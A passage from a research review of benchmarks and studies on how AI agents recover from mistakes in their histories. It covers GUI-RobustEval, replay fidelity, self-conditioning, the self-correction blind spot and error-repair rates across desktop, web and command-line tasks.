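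The Recovery-Bench results describe models that are now several generations old, and Letta does not appear to have published scores for later ones. Letta's *Context-Bench* (2025), a leaderboard last updated in February 2026, includes GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 but ranks them on other skills, such as finding information in files.

### GUI-RobustEval

GUI-RobustEval, the desktop benchmark by Bu and colleagues, starts the tested agent partway through a failed run in which experts have already located the mistake. Bu and colleagues collected about 1,500 failed runs by 12 agents on OSWorld. Experts found the step that caused each failure and assigned it one or more of 11 error types. They also corrected unrelated earlier mistakes, so that the chosen error was the first in the run. The benchmark has 1,216 test cases at error depths of 0, 1, 3 and 5. Human checking took seven days and cost $300,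 and the model calls cost another $100.

Each test starts from a saved system snapshot and replays the prefix. The agent under test then takes over, with the earlier steps in its history. The benchmark has two measures:

- **Error awareness** is the share of runs in which the agent's first thought after the handover acknowledges the error. A model, Qwen3-VL-Plus, makes this judgment, and agreed with human annotators on 96% to 97% of the samples from each of three agents.
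- **Post-error success** is the share of runs in which the agent completes the task.

Bu and colleagues define depth 0 in two incompatible ways. When they describe how they built the benchmark, a test at depth $d$ replays the root mistake and the next $d$ steps, so the agent at depth 0 would take over just after the mistake. When they describe the experiments, and again in the appendix, depth 0 is a prefix verified as correct, with no mistake.

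An example in Bu and colleagues' conference slides supports the second definition. A user wants to stop a website from opening whenever Chrome starts. The agent has already selected the right setting, but at step 4 it clicks a different one and then opens unrelated menus through step 8. The new agent takes over at step 9, and the slides label this "Error Depth 5". Steps 4 to 8 are five wrong steps, including the root mistake, while the first definition would require six for that depth.

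Depth 0 is therefore most likely a control without a mistake, although another slide repeats the first definition. We could not check the code in May 2026 because Bu and colleagues still listed the benchmark as in preparation for release. If depth counts the wrong steps, the benchmark's depths of 1, 3 and 5 correspond to 0, 2 and 4 further steps after the root mistake. OS-RecoveryEval instead places depth 0 right after the mistake, so depth 0 scores on the two benchmarks measure different things.

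The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three runs. The drop is the relative fall from depth 0 to depth 5, recomputed from those rates.

| Agent | Awareness | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 33.9 | 23.4 | 16.5 | 13.1 | 11.2 | 52 |
| Jedi-7B with GPT 5.1 | 34.6 | 55.8 | 44.2 | 32.2 | 29.1 | 48 |
| Qwen3-VL-Flash | 63.9 | 54.9 | 44.6 | 34.5 | 32.1 | 42 |
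| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 65.4 | 55.1 | 46.1 | 36.9 | 33.5 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | – | 5.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 75 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 5.9 | 28.7 | 15.6 | 8.1 | 10.4 | 64 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | – | 48.1 | 38.7 | 30.0 | 25.0 | 48 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 38.0 | 39.6 | 34.2 | 27.8 | 23.3 | 41 |
| OpenCUA-7B | 46.3 | 40.7 | 30.3 | 23.3 | 19.0 | 53 |
| OpenCUA-32B | 50.3 | 45.5 | 37.2 | 28.6 | 25.9 | 43 |
| RoTS-7B | 51.9 | 43.5 | 36.6 | 30.1 | 26.7 | 39 |
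| RoTS-32B | 58.8 | 49.7 | 41.8 | 36.5 | 33.2 | 33 |

Two of the printed drops are wrong. Bu and colleagues give 53% for OpenCUA-32B, but the drop calculated from its success rates is 43%. It therefore holds up better than the smaller OpenCUA-7B, although the printed figure makes it look no more robust. For RoTS-7B they give 38% instead of 39%, which is a rounding error. RoTS-32B, which they trained on recoveries from agents' mistakes, still has the smallest drop. Its success rate at depth 5 is almost the same as that of Qwen3-VL-Plus, which started from a higher rate.

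The depth-0 column provides much of the control that Recovery-Bench lacks. Qwen3-VL-Plus fails 66.5% of the tests at depth 5, but it also fails 44.9% at depth 0, where the prefix is correct. Averaged over all 12 agents, success falls from 40.8% at depth 0 to 32.4% at depth 1, 25.3% at depth 3 and 22.6% at depth 5. The first wrong step lowers success by 8.4 points, and the next four together lower it by another 9.8.

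If depth 0 contains no mistake, results at that depth should not count towards post-error success. Bu and colleagues report average success rates of 34.2% for RoTS-7B and 40.3% for RoTS-32B, but these include depth 0. Without it, the averages fall to 31.1% and 37.2%.

Agents with similar awareness can have very different success rates. GPT 5.1 recognised the error about as often by itself as when paired with Jedi-7B, a smaller model that works out where to click, but at depth 5 the pair completed 29.1% of tasks and GPT 5.1 alone completed 11.2%. The pair was also far better at depth 0, so much of this gap reflects general skill with a desktop rather than skill at recovery. Awareness is scored only on the agent's first thought after the handover, so an agent that notices the problem one step later scores the same as one that never does. Some mistakes have no visible effect until several steps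 have passed.

Recovery depended heavily on the type of error. Across five agents, average success was 45.4% after a typing error, 43.1% after a click on the wrong interface element and 42.6% after an action with no effect. It was 16.7% when the agent had misunderstood the task and 12.7% when it had worked on the wrong file, cell range or other target. This wrong-target category is the closest to renaming the wrong table. The lowest rate was 11.1%, for agents that failed to stop when they had finished or when the task was impossible. That category has only 13 base runs, and typing errors have 21, so their exact rates are uncertain. The error types with lower success rates may also occur in harder tasks.

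### Does the replay reproduce the state?

A replay is useful only if it restores the state the original agent was in. *Belayer* (2026), a system for restarting agents after crashes during training, requires the files, the running processes and the model's context to come from the same point in the run. If a test restores the files but not a running database server, the model's context will refer to a server that is no longer running.

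Repeating the recorded actions should restart such programs, but the actions may have different effects the second time. *Belayer* gives the time of day as one cause. In the database example, the original run might have lasted long enough for the scheduled job at step 15 to record that there were no customers. A replay that takes two minutes could finish before the job runs, leaving the agent with less damage to repair.

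Bu and colleagues turn off automatic updates and notifications, and human annotators confirm that each prefix replays consistently. Bang and colleagues repeat every action sequence several times and keep it only if it completes the task each time. They then use a model to verify the rebuilt state before testing recovery. Filtering out inconsistent sequences makes the test more reliable, but it also removes tasks that depend on live websites, timing or other unstable conditions, where recovery may well be harder.

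An accurately restored state does not guarantee the same result. *FailPoint-X* (2026), a robotics benchmark, describes rerunning one policy from the same restored state, with the same random seed and the same model of graphics card. The original run stopped at step 371 because of a fault in the physics simulation, but the rerun continued to the 1,200-step limit without that fault. Both counted as failures, so the score did not change, but a result based on one run per state could easily have changed. Two other policies reproduced their original outcomes in the same number of steps.

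### Formats, step limits and clean prefixes

Agents record their work in different formats. One may write long reasoning and click by coordinates, while another writes short summaries and names the button. GUI-RobustEval converts every step into a common executable form and then into the format of the agent taking over. Bu and colleagues acknowledge that this conversion is a limitation, but argue that trends within one agent remain valid because the conversion is the same at every depth. That argument is reasonable for the drop from depth 0 to depth 5, but comparisons between agents are less reliable because the converted history may resemble one agent's usual records more closely than another's.

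The step limit creates a different problem, because the prefix counts toward it. Each GUI-RobustEval run may last 50 steps, so an agent that takes over after step 10 has 40 left, and one that takes over after step 35 has 15. Deeper tests of the same task also leave fewer steps, but the difference between depths 0 and 5 is only five steps, which probably explains little of the fall in success. RoTS-7B's success fell by 16.8 points between those depths, whereas raising the limit from 15 to 50 steps on ordinary OSWorld tasks increased its success by only 4.6 points. The step limit could matter much more after a long prefix.

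Correcting the earlier part of each prefix, as OS-RecoveryEval also does, lets researchers study one mistake at a time. But many real failures have no single turning point, as Rahman and colleagues found, and a test built around one root mistake can't represent them. An agent might recover well from one wrong click in an otherwise perfect history and badly from the same click after three smaller errors. Results from clean prefixes may therefore overstate how well agents recover in real runs.

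Tests at greater depths have another selection problem. OS-RecoveryEval has 619 cases at depth 0 but only 180 at depth 25, presumably because many of the original runs ended sooner. The runs that continued for 25 steps after the mistake may come from longer tasks, or from agents that were slow to give up. A lower recovery rate at depth 25 may therefore be partly due to the different mix of cases. Comparing depths using only the failures that reached all of them would remove this problem but leave a smaller sample.

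### A protocol for a sound test

1. Run the agent under test on new tasks and collect its own mistakes. If there are too few, add other agents' mistakes and report the two groups separately.
2. Have two people independently mark the root mistake and the first later step at which the agent could have noticed it. Include handovers after that step.
3. Save the files, running processes, external records and history from the same moment. Rebuild each state several times, check more than the screenshot, and report how many cases this check removed.
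4. Start some runs just before the mistake and others at fixed depths after it. Use the same set of failures at every depth.
5. Run the agent several times from a clean start on the same tasks, with new runs that played no part in selecting them.
6. Give the agent the same number of steps after every handover, however long the prefix was.
7. Check the format conversion by converting some of the agent's own successful prefixes into the common format and back. Its success rate should be about the same as with the originals.
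8. Keep a second version of each prefix with its other mistakes left in, and report results for the clean and original versions separately.

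## Does it matter whose mistakes are in the history?

Collecting an agent's own mistakes takes a lot of work because each new agent needs a fresh set, while one archive of failed runs can be used to test many agents. Whether mistakes made by others can replace an agent's own depends on how errors in the history affect the agent reading it. Seeing earlier errors might make an agent more likely to make new ones, no matter who made the earlier ones. An agent might also treat errors in its own turns differently from the same errors elsewhere.

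### Do visible errors lead to more errors?

Agents often do worse late in a run, which could be due to their earlier errors or to the longer history. Sinha and colleagues separated the two effects with their running-sum task. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns numbers to words, and each turn names a word whose number the model must add to the total. They replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which a chosen share of the totals was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored each update separately, so a model did not lose points just because the previous total was wrong.

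Even when every earlier answer was correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which is an effect of length. Accuracy at the same turn fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Because the histories were equally long, the errors must have caused the extra loss. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of errors self-conditioning. They suggest that a language model tends to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a record full of errors is likely to continue with more errors.

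Larger models handled long histories better than smaller ones did, but not histories with errors. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but got worse as the error rate in the history rose.

By contrast, Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which reason at length before they answer, kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less inclined to continue a pattern. The harness also removed their earlier reasoning from the history, and their new reasoning did not refer back to previous answers. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning did not protect Gemma3 models from the effect of earlier errors. Prompts to recheck the earlier total had mixed results, but keeping only the most recent turns in the history helped.

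Ignoring old answers is safe in this task because the prompt still contains the dictionary and every word so far. The agent that renamed the wrong table can't safely ignore its history, because it needs it to find out which queries and scripts it has changed.

To see whether real agents have the problem, Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA (general assistance), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in text) resembled self-conditioning. These figures are only suggestive, because an agent that makes the same mistake five times may be copying itself or may never have known how to do the step. In Letta's handover test, scores were lowest with the full action history, which also suggests that errors in the history lead to more errors, but those errors came from another model.

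### Repeated answers and persistent values

The effect is more direct when the history contains a wrong answer to the same question the model must now answer. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) built conversations in which the model had apparently answered a question wrongly, and the user repeated the question without comment. Five such answers reduced the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on coding problems by 36% on average. Earlier wrong answers reduced it by 37% on spatial reasoning problems. In three small open-weight models, one earlier wrong answer reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 10% to 42%, and five reduced it by 24% to 62%.

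A mistake in the history can mislead a model even if the model wouldn't have made that mistake itself. Nam and colleagues tested seven small models on graduate-level science questions with four options. They picked one of the three wrong options at random and repeated it five times in the history. If the history had no influence, about a third of the models' wrong answers would have matched that option. Between 65% and 94% did, depending on the model.

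Gemini 2.5 Pro was affected even though it could think for up to 2,048 tokens before answering, which seems to conflict with the result for Qwen3. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. In the running-sum task, an old total is rarely the right answer to a new turn, so a model gains little by copying it. In the pigeonholing test, the old answer always fits the question, and the user has not objected to it. An agent retrying a failed step is in a similar position, except that it usually also has an error message. The evidence that thinking removes the effect is therefore good for one family of models on one artificial task, but weak for agents in general.

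A wrong value can also persist without causing new mistakes. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process a ledger one record at a time, with thinking turned off. For each record, the model had to raise a counter by one, add two numbers, copy a code and recognise codes it had seen before. The model made no counter errors in 8,000 undisturbed steps. At about step 100, Serval then altered one of the model's own lines so that the counter was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and was still exactly 10 too high at the last check, 20 steps later.

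Sinha and colleagues would score each of those later steps as correct, because the model added one every time. In both studies, models rely on the contents of their earlier lines. The results differ on whether errors lead to further errors, perhaps because adding one is much easier than looking up a two-digit number and adding it. The table agent's run is closer to Serval's case, because the agent renamed the wrong table once and then spent ten steps competently making everything else match.

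Serval also found failures that no earlier error could explain. When a block of irrelevant text preceded every message, the counter went wrong in all 20 runs, although it had been correct until then. Stating the true count before every message prevented this. Stating it only once, after the first counter error, produced a lasting correction in only 4 of 15 runs. If this carries over to agents, one correct observation may not be enough to displace a wrong belief that appears many times in the history. But the counter is a trivial task, and Serval tested the correction on only one small model.

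### The same error in a different role

These experiments show that errors in a history can do harm whoever made them. They don't show whether a model treats its own errors in a special way. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by placing an identical error in two positions. In one version, the model's reply already contains the statement that 1 + 1 is 3, and the model continues from there. In the other, the user's message contains the statement, and the model answers it. Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

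$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}$$

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its accuracy when an error appears in its own reply instead of the user's message. The average blind spot across 14 open-weight models without reasoning training was 64.5%, equivalent to a fall in accuracy from 80% to 28.4%, for example. The errors ranged from a wrong number in a trivial question to flawed solutions of mathematics problems. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

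The models evidently could correct many of these errors but did not. Tsui traces this to their training data. In five common collections of example answers, the typical answer contained no words like "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. In two collections written by reasoning models, the median answer contained 30 and 170 such words, respectively. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. Training on examples that contain corrections also reduced it, as these results for Llama-3.1-8B show.

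| Type of error | Original blind spot | After training on 5,306 reasoning examples | After DeepSeek's training on 600,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple wrong answer | 82.9% | 8.8% | 49.0% |
| Error inserted into a school mathematics solution | 97.1% | 34.7% | 13.4% |
| Error a language model made in a mathematics solution | 88.9% | 21.2% | 0.5% |

Reasoning models had a small blind spot or a negative one, meaning they did better when the error was in their own reply. This agrees with the Qwen3 result on the running sum. An agent built on a reasoning model may therefore be much less affected, though Tsui did not test agents. An agent also normally starts a new turn after each tool result, whereas Tsui's models had to correct themselves in the middle of a reply.

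Tsui inserted the errors in both versions of the experiment, so the tested model had written none of them. The experiment therefore measures the effect of the role in which an error appears, not the effect of having made it. Tsui's main result can't support the claim that generating a word suppresses a model's ability to detect an error in it. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) nevertheless takes the blind spot as established and looks for a formal reason for that suppression.

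There is similar evidence for models that use tools. *Do LLMs Catch Their Own Mistakes?* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents ReflecTool-Bench, which has 968 dialogues with inserted errors and covers 88 software tools. In one task, a model diagnoses errors in other parties' dialogues, and in the other, it detects and repairs mistakes in its own earlier tool use. The 12 tested models did much worse on the second task, and they found users' errors more reliably than assistants' errors. But the second task requires repair as well as diagnosis, so the drop can't be due entirely to whose mistakes they were.

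Errors also reduce accuracy when they appear in the user's message. Nam and colleagues found that when the user suggested and endorsed a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 45% on coding problems and 39% on spatial ones, compared with a history that had no error. These drops were slightly larger than those caused by the model's own apparent mistakes. A model could correct a user's errors more often than its own, as Tsui found, and still be less accurate with either kind of error in its history than with none.

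### Mistakes the model really made

Inserted errors may be much easier to notice than real ones. Tsui also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as coming from someone else. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Those few are errors that a model could recognise but had missed in its own output. The rest might reflect missing knowledge, in which case attributing them to someone else would not help. A model's uncorrected mistakes are the ones it failed to notice, so they are harder to catch than errors that a researcher has chosen.

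*Illusions of reflection* (2025) found a similar weakness in eight frontier models that were asked to write items for a scientific test under fixed rules, criticise their work and revise it. The models often broke the same rule again when revising, even though they had the criticism available. Revision improved the results slightly, but much of that improvement seems to have come from producing a valid item by chance.

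Training results also suggest that inserted errors differ from a model's own. Nam and colleagues trained models using reinforcement learning with wrong answers inserted into the history. When the history contained inserted errors, these models were 43% more accurate than models trained with standard reinforcement learning. The gain did not reliably carry over to conversations in which a model had to improve on its own failed attempts. A model that ignores a misleading answer can still fail because it can't find the right one. Kumar and colleagues had seen similarly poor transfer when training on recorded corrections, so they trained on the model's current mistakes instead.

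### What a borrowed history changes

A real mistake by another agent isn't artificial in the way an inserted error is, but the record may still be unfamiliar to the tested agent. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured how models respond to unfamiliar text using entropy, which is low when a model strongly favours a few possible next words and high when it spreads probability over many. Five chat models each read their own and one another's answers to the same 20 prompts. Every model had the lowest entropy on its own text. Across model families, entropy was three to four times lower on a model's own text than on text from elsewhere. The effect was roughly absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and strongest in those with about 70 billion.

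Higher entropy means the model's next step is less predictable, which could help it abandon a bad plan or lead it into new errors. G. and Lindsey conclude that a model's behaviour after inserted text differs from its natural behaviour. They did not test agents, whose histories already mix their own words with files and tool output, so the size of the effect in a replayed run is unknown.

A borrowed record may also leave out the reasoning behind the wrong step. It might show the command that renamed `customers` but not the misread line that led to it. The agent that made the mistake could check that line again if its harness keeps the reasoning, while an agent that takes over has to work out why the command was there. But the omission might make recovery easier, because the new agent doesn't have to read an argument for choosing the wrong table.

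Sinha and colleagues point out that if testers change an action but leave the original reasoning in place, the history contradicts itself and the test measures how the model handles the contradiction. Deleting the reasoning also caused trouble, because models that saw earlier answers without reasoning stopped reasoning in later turns. A program can write faulty reasoning to match the mistake, but it still has to specify where each error starts, since a wrong total can come from a wrong lookup or from bad addition.

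### Can models tell that the history is not theirs?

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this with harmless preferences, such as choosing between indie games and blockbusters. They kept only questions that a model answered the same way in seven wordings. They then inserted text in the model's voice that argued for the opposite choice, let the model continue, and asked it whether any of its earlier text had come from someone else. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed the insertion in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where the text was, and never flagged an untouched conversation. When the question gave it more help, it detected 95% of insertions into its reasoning.

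A model can also react to foreign text without reporting it. When an entire earlier turn was false, Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference in 28% of cases while saying it had written everything. Across the tested models, the tendency to detect insertions was almost unrelated to the tendency to resist them (correlation 0.08). Differences in style mainly affected detection, and conflict with the model's own preference mainly affected resistance. Rewriting a borrowed history in the tested agent's style might therefore hide its origin but still leave the agent's behaviour unnatural.

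The results were less consistent for long coding runs on SWE-bench. Gemini models and GPT-5.2 were more likely to accept a run as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned almost every run, including most of its own successful ones. Both tendencies matter for tests that start after a mistake, because an agent might disown a failed run that it produced. Some of the apparent skill at detection came from a software fault that added hidden tags to GPT-5.2's messages when the conversations were reloaded. Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as evidence, and removing them changed the results substantially.

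In a separate test with 2,772 conversations, several models could tell replaced turns from original ones better than chance when asked. When Wang and colleagues only asked them to continue, almost none mentioned the replacement, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did. An agent in a replayed run will therefore seldom say that the history isn't its own, and testers can't take its silence as evidence that the history had no effect.

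The direction of the bias is uncertain. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models judged actions more favourably when the actions appeared to be their own. So an agent may be quicker to question a mistake it suspects someone else made, and testing it on a borrowed failure would then overstate how well it recovers from its own. Unfamiliar formatting or missing reasoning could have the opposite effect.

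### Comparing agents from the same failures

A major advantage of borrowed failures is that every agent can start from the same state. If each agent is tested only on its own mistakes, a better agent may get a worse score because the mistakes it still makes are harder to repair. Tsui makes a related argument for inserted errors. When a model fails to correct a natural error, it may lack the necessary knowledge or may have failed to use it, and the test doesn't show which. Inserting an error that the model can correct when it appears in another position removes that ambiguity.

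Suppose that agent A makes 10 mistakes on a set of tasks, all of them subtle, and agent B makes 50, including many simple slips. Each agent then takes over all 60 failed runs, with these recovery rates:

| Agent that takes over | After A's mistakes | After B's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 80% |
| B | 10% | 70% |

A scores 10 points higher than B in both columns. But if each agent faces only its own mistakes, A scores 20% and B scores 70%. A shared set of failures is the better way to compare their skill at repair.

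Testing every agent on every other agent's failures also shows whether ownership matters. Let $R_{ij}$ be agent $i$'s recovery rate after agent $j$'s mistakes. Suppose that it is the sum of the agent's skill, the ease of repairing those mistakes, and an extra amount $d$ that applies only when the mistakes are the agent's own. For two agents, skill and ease cancel out, leaving

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(R_{AA} + R_{BB} - R_{AB} - R_{BA}\right)$$

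In the table, $d$ is zero, so neither agent is better or worse at repairing a mistake because the mistake is its own. If A had repaired only 10% of its own mistakes, $d$ would be −5 points. The formula assumes that the three parts add up, which may not hold if, for example, one agent is especially good at repairing simple slips. Tests with more agents could check this assumption, but they would need to use the same history format for every agent. Otherwise, the effect of an unfamiliar format would look like an effect of ownership.

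Even when $d$ is zero, a shared test can't replace a test on A's own mistakes for every purpose. A developer who wants to know what happens after A makes a mistake in use needs the 20% figure, because the 80% measures how well A recovers from B's mistakes.

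## How often do agents recover from their own mistakes, and what decides it?

Recordings of ordinary runs give the most direct estimate of how agents fare after their own mistakes, because both the errors and the history leading up to them are the agent's own. In 2026, two research groups annotated large collections of these runs. One found that agents repaired 54.8% of their errors on desktop tasks, and the other found that agents solved the task in 30.5% of runs with a mistake. The figures differ mostly because the groups counted different things.

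### Repaired errors and completed tasks

Duan and colleagues built the ReInBench dataset from 1,259 runs containing 1,403 errors. Agents worked on OSWorld desktop tasks in 986 of the runs, and an agent using GPT-5 worked on websites in the other 273. Two language models marked the errors independently, and three researchers checked every annotation. An error counted as repaired if the recording showed local recovery.

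By this measure, agents repaired 659 of 1,202 errors on desktop tasks (54.8%) and 66 of 201 on web tasks (32.8%). The median repair took two steps on the desktop and three on the web, but the slowest took 78 and 48. In about a quarter of the repairs, annotators could not find a point where the agent noticed the error. For example, an agent might switch back and forth between two product pages without learning anything new, then choose the right product.

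The web rate may be too low, because those recordings had no screenshots and annotators counted a repair only if they could see evidence of it. The web agent also used a different model, so we can't conclude from the gap that web errors are harder to repair. Comparing the three desktop models is fairer because they attempted the same tasks.

| Model | Errors per run | Errors repaired | Errors repaired on tasks where all three models erred |
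|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.9 | 45.6% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0 | 65.9% | 64.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.8 | 60.9% | 52.7% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 made about half as many errors per run as the older Claude model and repaired a larger share of them. Small models do much worse. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, using software tools, recovered from only 18.7% of its wrong steps, as judged by another model.

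Rahman and colleagues counted runs instead of errors. They selected a benchmark called TRAVERSE from a corpus of 2,518 runs, and the 30.5% refers to the 1,122 runs in that corpus that contain an identifiable first mistake. In 38.5% of those, the agent's later reasoning never acknowledged the mistake. Agents that did notice usually did so because the environment had printed an error message. They caught the mistake without an error message in only about one run in seven.

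The 30.5% from Rahman and colleagues is a rate of task recovery. It covers only decisions that take the task off course, whereas Duan and colleagues count even a click on the wrong field as an error.

In ReInBench, agents completed 60% of runs in which they had repaired every error, but only about 20% of those in which they had repaired only some or none. On average, they had repaired 71.9% of the errors in successful runs and 37.8% in unsuccessful ones. If agents that repaired only some of their errors repaired about half, these figures imply that agents completed about 36% of all runs with an error, which is close to the 30.5% reported by Rahman and colleagues. Both studies therefore suggest that agents complete about a third of the tasks in which they make a mistake, even though they repair about half of their individual errors.

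Runs in which the agent repaired only some of its errors succeeded no more often than runs in which it repaired none. A run can be partly repaired only if it contains at least two errors, so the partly repaired runs were probably going worse to begin with.

### Software engineering and command-line tasks

The 30.5% averages two very different rates, 72% in software engineering and 19% on the command line. Command-line runs pull the average down because they make up 74% of all runs with a first mistake. If the two kinds of work had equal weight, the average would be about 46%.

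Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback from the environment. In software engineering, agents failed to catch the mistake through their own reasoning in 76% of cases, but a failing test or an error report often exposed it, and a passing test confirmed the repair. Command-line agents usually noticed that something was wrong but had no equally good way to check a fix.

Command-line tasks could also be harder. Runs without a labelled mistake provide a baseline, though some of these failed too, because a run can go wrong gradually. Agents solved about 77% of these runs in software engineering and 51% on the command line, as calculated from the published shares. Success rates in runs with a labelled mistake were lower by about 5 percentage points in software engineering and 32 on the command line. Difficulty explains part of the gap in recovery, but the much larger drop on the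 command line fits the explanation based on feedback. However, the study did not vary the feedback, and Rahman and colleagues describe these findings as directional. A stronger experiment would give agents the same tasks with and without tests they can run.

Noticing a mistake made little difference to whether agents recovered from it. Agents recovered in 76% of software engineering runs whether or not they had noticed the mistake. In command-line runs, they recovered 18% of the time when they had noticed and 16% when they had not. (This comparison apparently leaves out some runs, since 76% is higher than the overall software rate of 72%.) Agents that noticed their mistakes were mostly doing command-line tasks, where recovery was rare either way, so pooling the two kinds of work makes noticing look harmful.

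### Do wrong steps lead to more wrong steps?

Wrong steps tend to occur close together. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. On the command line, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

A simple model with two states, correct and wrong, shows how much this clustering matters. Let $a$ be the probability of a wrong step after a correct one, and $b$ the probability of a wrong step after a wrong one. In the long run, the share of wrong steps $p$ must satisfy

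$$p = (1-p)a + pb, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{a}{1-b+a}$$

This gives a share of wrong steps of 4.8% for software engineering and 11.2% for the command line. If a wrong step did not change the chance that the next one was wrong, so that $b = a$, the shares would be 3.0% and 5.3%. The actual shares were 4.3% (737 of 17,117 steps) and 10.9% (6,257 of 57,622). Any long sequence of steps nearly satisfies this equation when $a$ and $b$ are calculated from that sequence, so the close match is not evidence for the model.

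In this model, a streak of wrong steps lasts $1/(1-b)$ steps on average, which is 1.7 in software engineering and 2.4 on the command line. A streak can end without a repair, because an agent can follow a wrong step with a sensible one without undoing the damage. In these two domains, 84.1% of failed runs ended on a step that annotators had labelled correct. We therefore can't use $1-b$ as the repair probability in the earlier calculations of compounding error.

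The clustering also doesn't prove that one mistake causes the next. Suppose that 11% of runs have a task far too hard for the agent, and 75% of the steps in those runs are wrong. In the other 89%, only 3% of steps are wrong. Within each run, every step has the same chance of being wrong, whatever came before it. Among 100 such runs of 100 steps each, the runs with the hard tasks produce 825 wrong steps and the rest produce 267, so most wrong steps occur where the next step is also likely to be wrong. Across all the runs, the next step is wrong 57% of the time after a wrong step and 5% of the time after a correct one. These rates are close to the command-line figures, although no step in the example affects another.

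The example is extreme, but runs do differ. If all command-line runs followed the two-state model with the same $a$ and $b$, about 18% of runs of average length (31 steps) would contain no wrong step. In fact, 1,022 of the 1,851 runs (55%) contained none. Variation in length explains some of the gap, since short runs offer fewer chances to go wrong, but differences in task difficulty and model strength probably matter too.

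The labelling may add to the clustering. *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) annotated failed runs by tracing the error back from the failing test through the earlier steps that had produced it, a method likely to mark connected steps as wrong. Rahman and colleagues took some of their runs from that collection and checked the labels.

Mistakes probably persist in part because errors in an agent's history can produce new ones, as Sinha and colleagues showed in their running-sum experiments. To measure the size of this effect, researchers could restart an agent many times from just before and just after a wrong step, as Shen and colleagues did, and compare how often its later steps are wrong in each case.

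### What newer models do after a mistake

Most of this evidence comes from models released in 2025. The software and command-line runs in the TRAVERSE corpus used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi K2. There appears to be no study of ordinary runs as large as this for models from late 2026, but two tests have restarted newer models after a mistake.

OS-RecoveryEval, the desktop test in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, restarted agents from various points after the mistake in their own failed runs. Claude Opus 4.8 completed the task in 23.7% of these restarts, GPT-5.5 in 21.7% and Kimi-K3 in 12.0%. The test excludes every mistake from which the agent recovered the first time, because it uses only runs that ended in failure, so these rates don't show that the models recover less often than those of 2025. GPT-5.5 solved 85.0% of the tasks from a clean start and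 contributed only 27 failures, which probably included the mistakes that were hardest for it to recover from.

GPT-6.1-sol is the newest model in either test. Dokme and colleagues ran it on 75 errors in SecondChance, most of which came from other models. Without help, it repaired 21% of the errors and achieved what they call complete recovery in 16%. Complete recovery also required finishing the task and, where there was a user, meeting further conditions such as telling the user about the error. With a description of the error and a repair plan, complete recovery rose to 27%. Some of the errors had no possible fix. On the 37 that Dokme and colleagues had shown in advance could be fixed, the rate with a plan was 54%.

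These tests confirm that strong recent models often fail to repair an existing mistake, but they can't show how often such models recover in ordinary use.

### Which errors are hard to repair?

OS-RecoveryEval gives the clearest breakdown by type of error. When agents took over immediately after a mistake, without help, they recovered in 48 of 619 cases. They recovered from 33 of 118 execution slips, such as misplaced clicks or typing errors, but from none of the roughly 130 planning errors. A misplaced click usually changes the screen in an unexpected way, while a flawed plan can produce a long series of screens that all look normal.

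Each case was also run with two kinds of hint. Telling the agent that an earlier step had been wrong produced 15 more recoveries, 13 of them from errors of perception, such as misreading a figure. Telling it where the mistake was produced another 23, 19 of them from planning errors. Agents almost never recovered from errors about when to stop, such as declaring an unfinished task complete. Even when told where the mistake was, they recovered in only two of about 145 such cases.

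Agents often failed to recover even when told where their mistake was. When a mistake in one application had affected work in another, agents returned to the first application in 33% of runs without help and in 93% when told the location. But only about one in ten of the runs in which they returned ended in recovery, with or without the hint. In the rest, agents typically failed to repair the damage. Time also matters, since no agent recovered without help 25 steps after the mistake, when the screenshot of the mistake had dropped out of the history.

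Dokme and colleagues found a similar limit with software tools. Telling most models that they had made an error, or where it was, didn't make much difference, but giving them a repair plan did. GPT-6.1-sol was an exception. On customer-service tasks, it repaired 24% of errors without help, 29% when told there was an error, 37% when told where it was and 42% when given a plan. These comparisons are more convincing than the one between agents that noticed their errors and agents that didn't, because every condition started from the same error and the same state.

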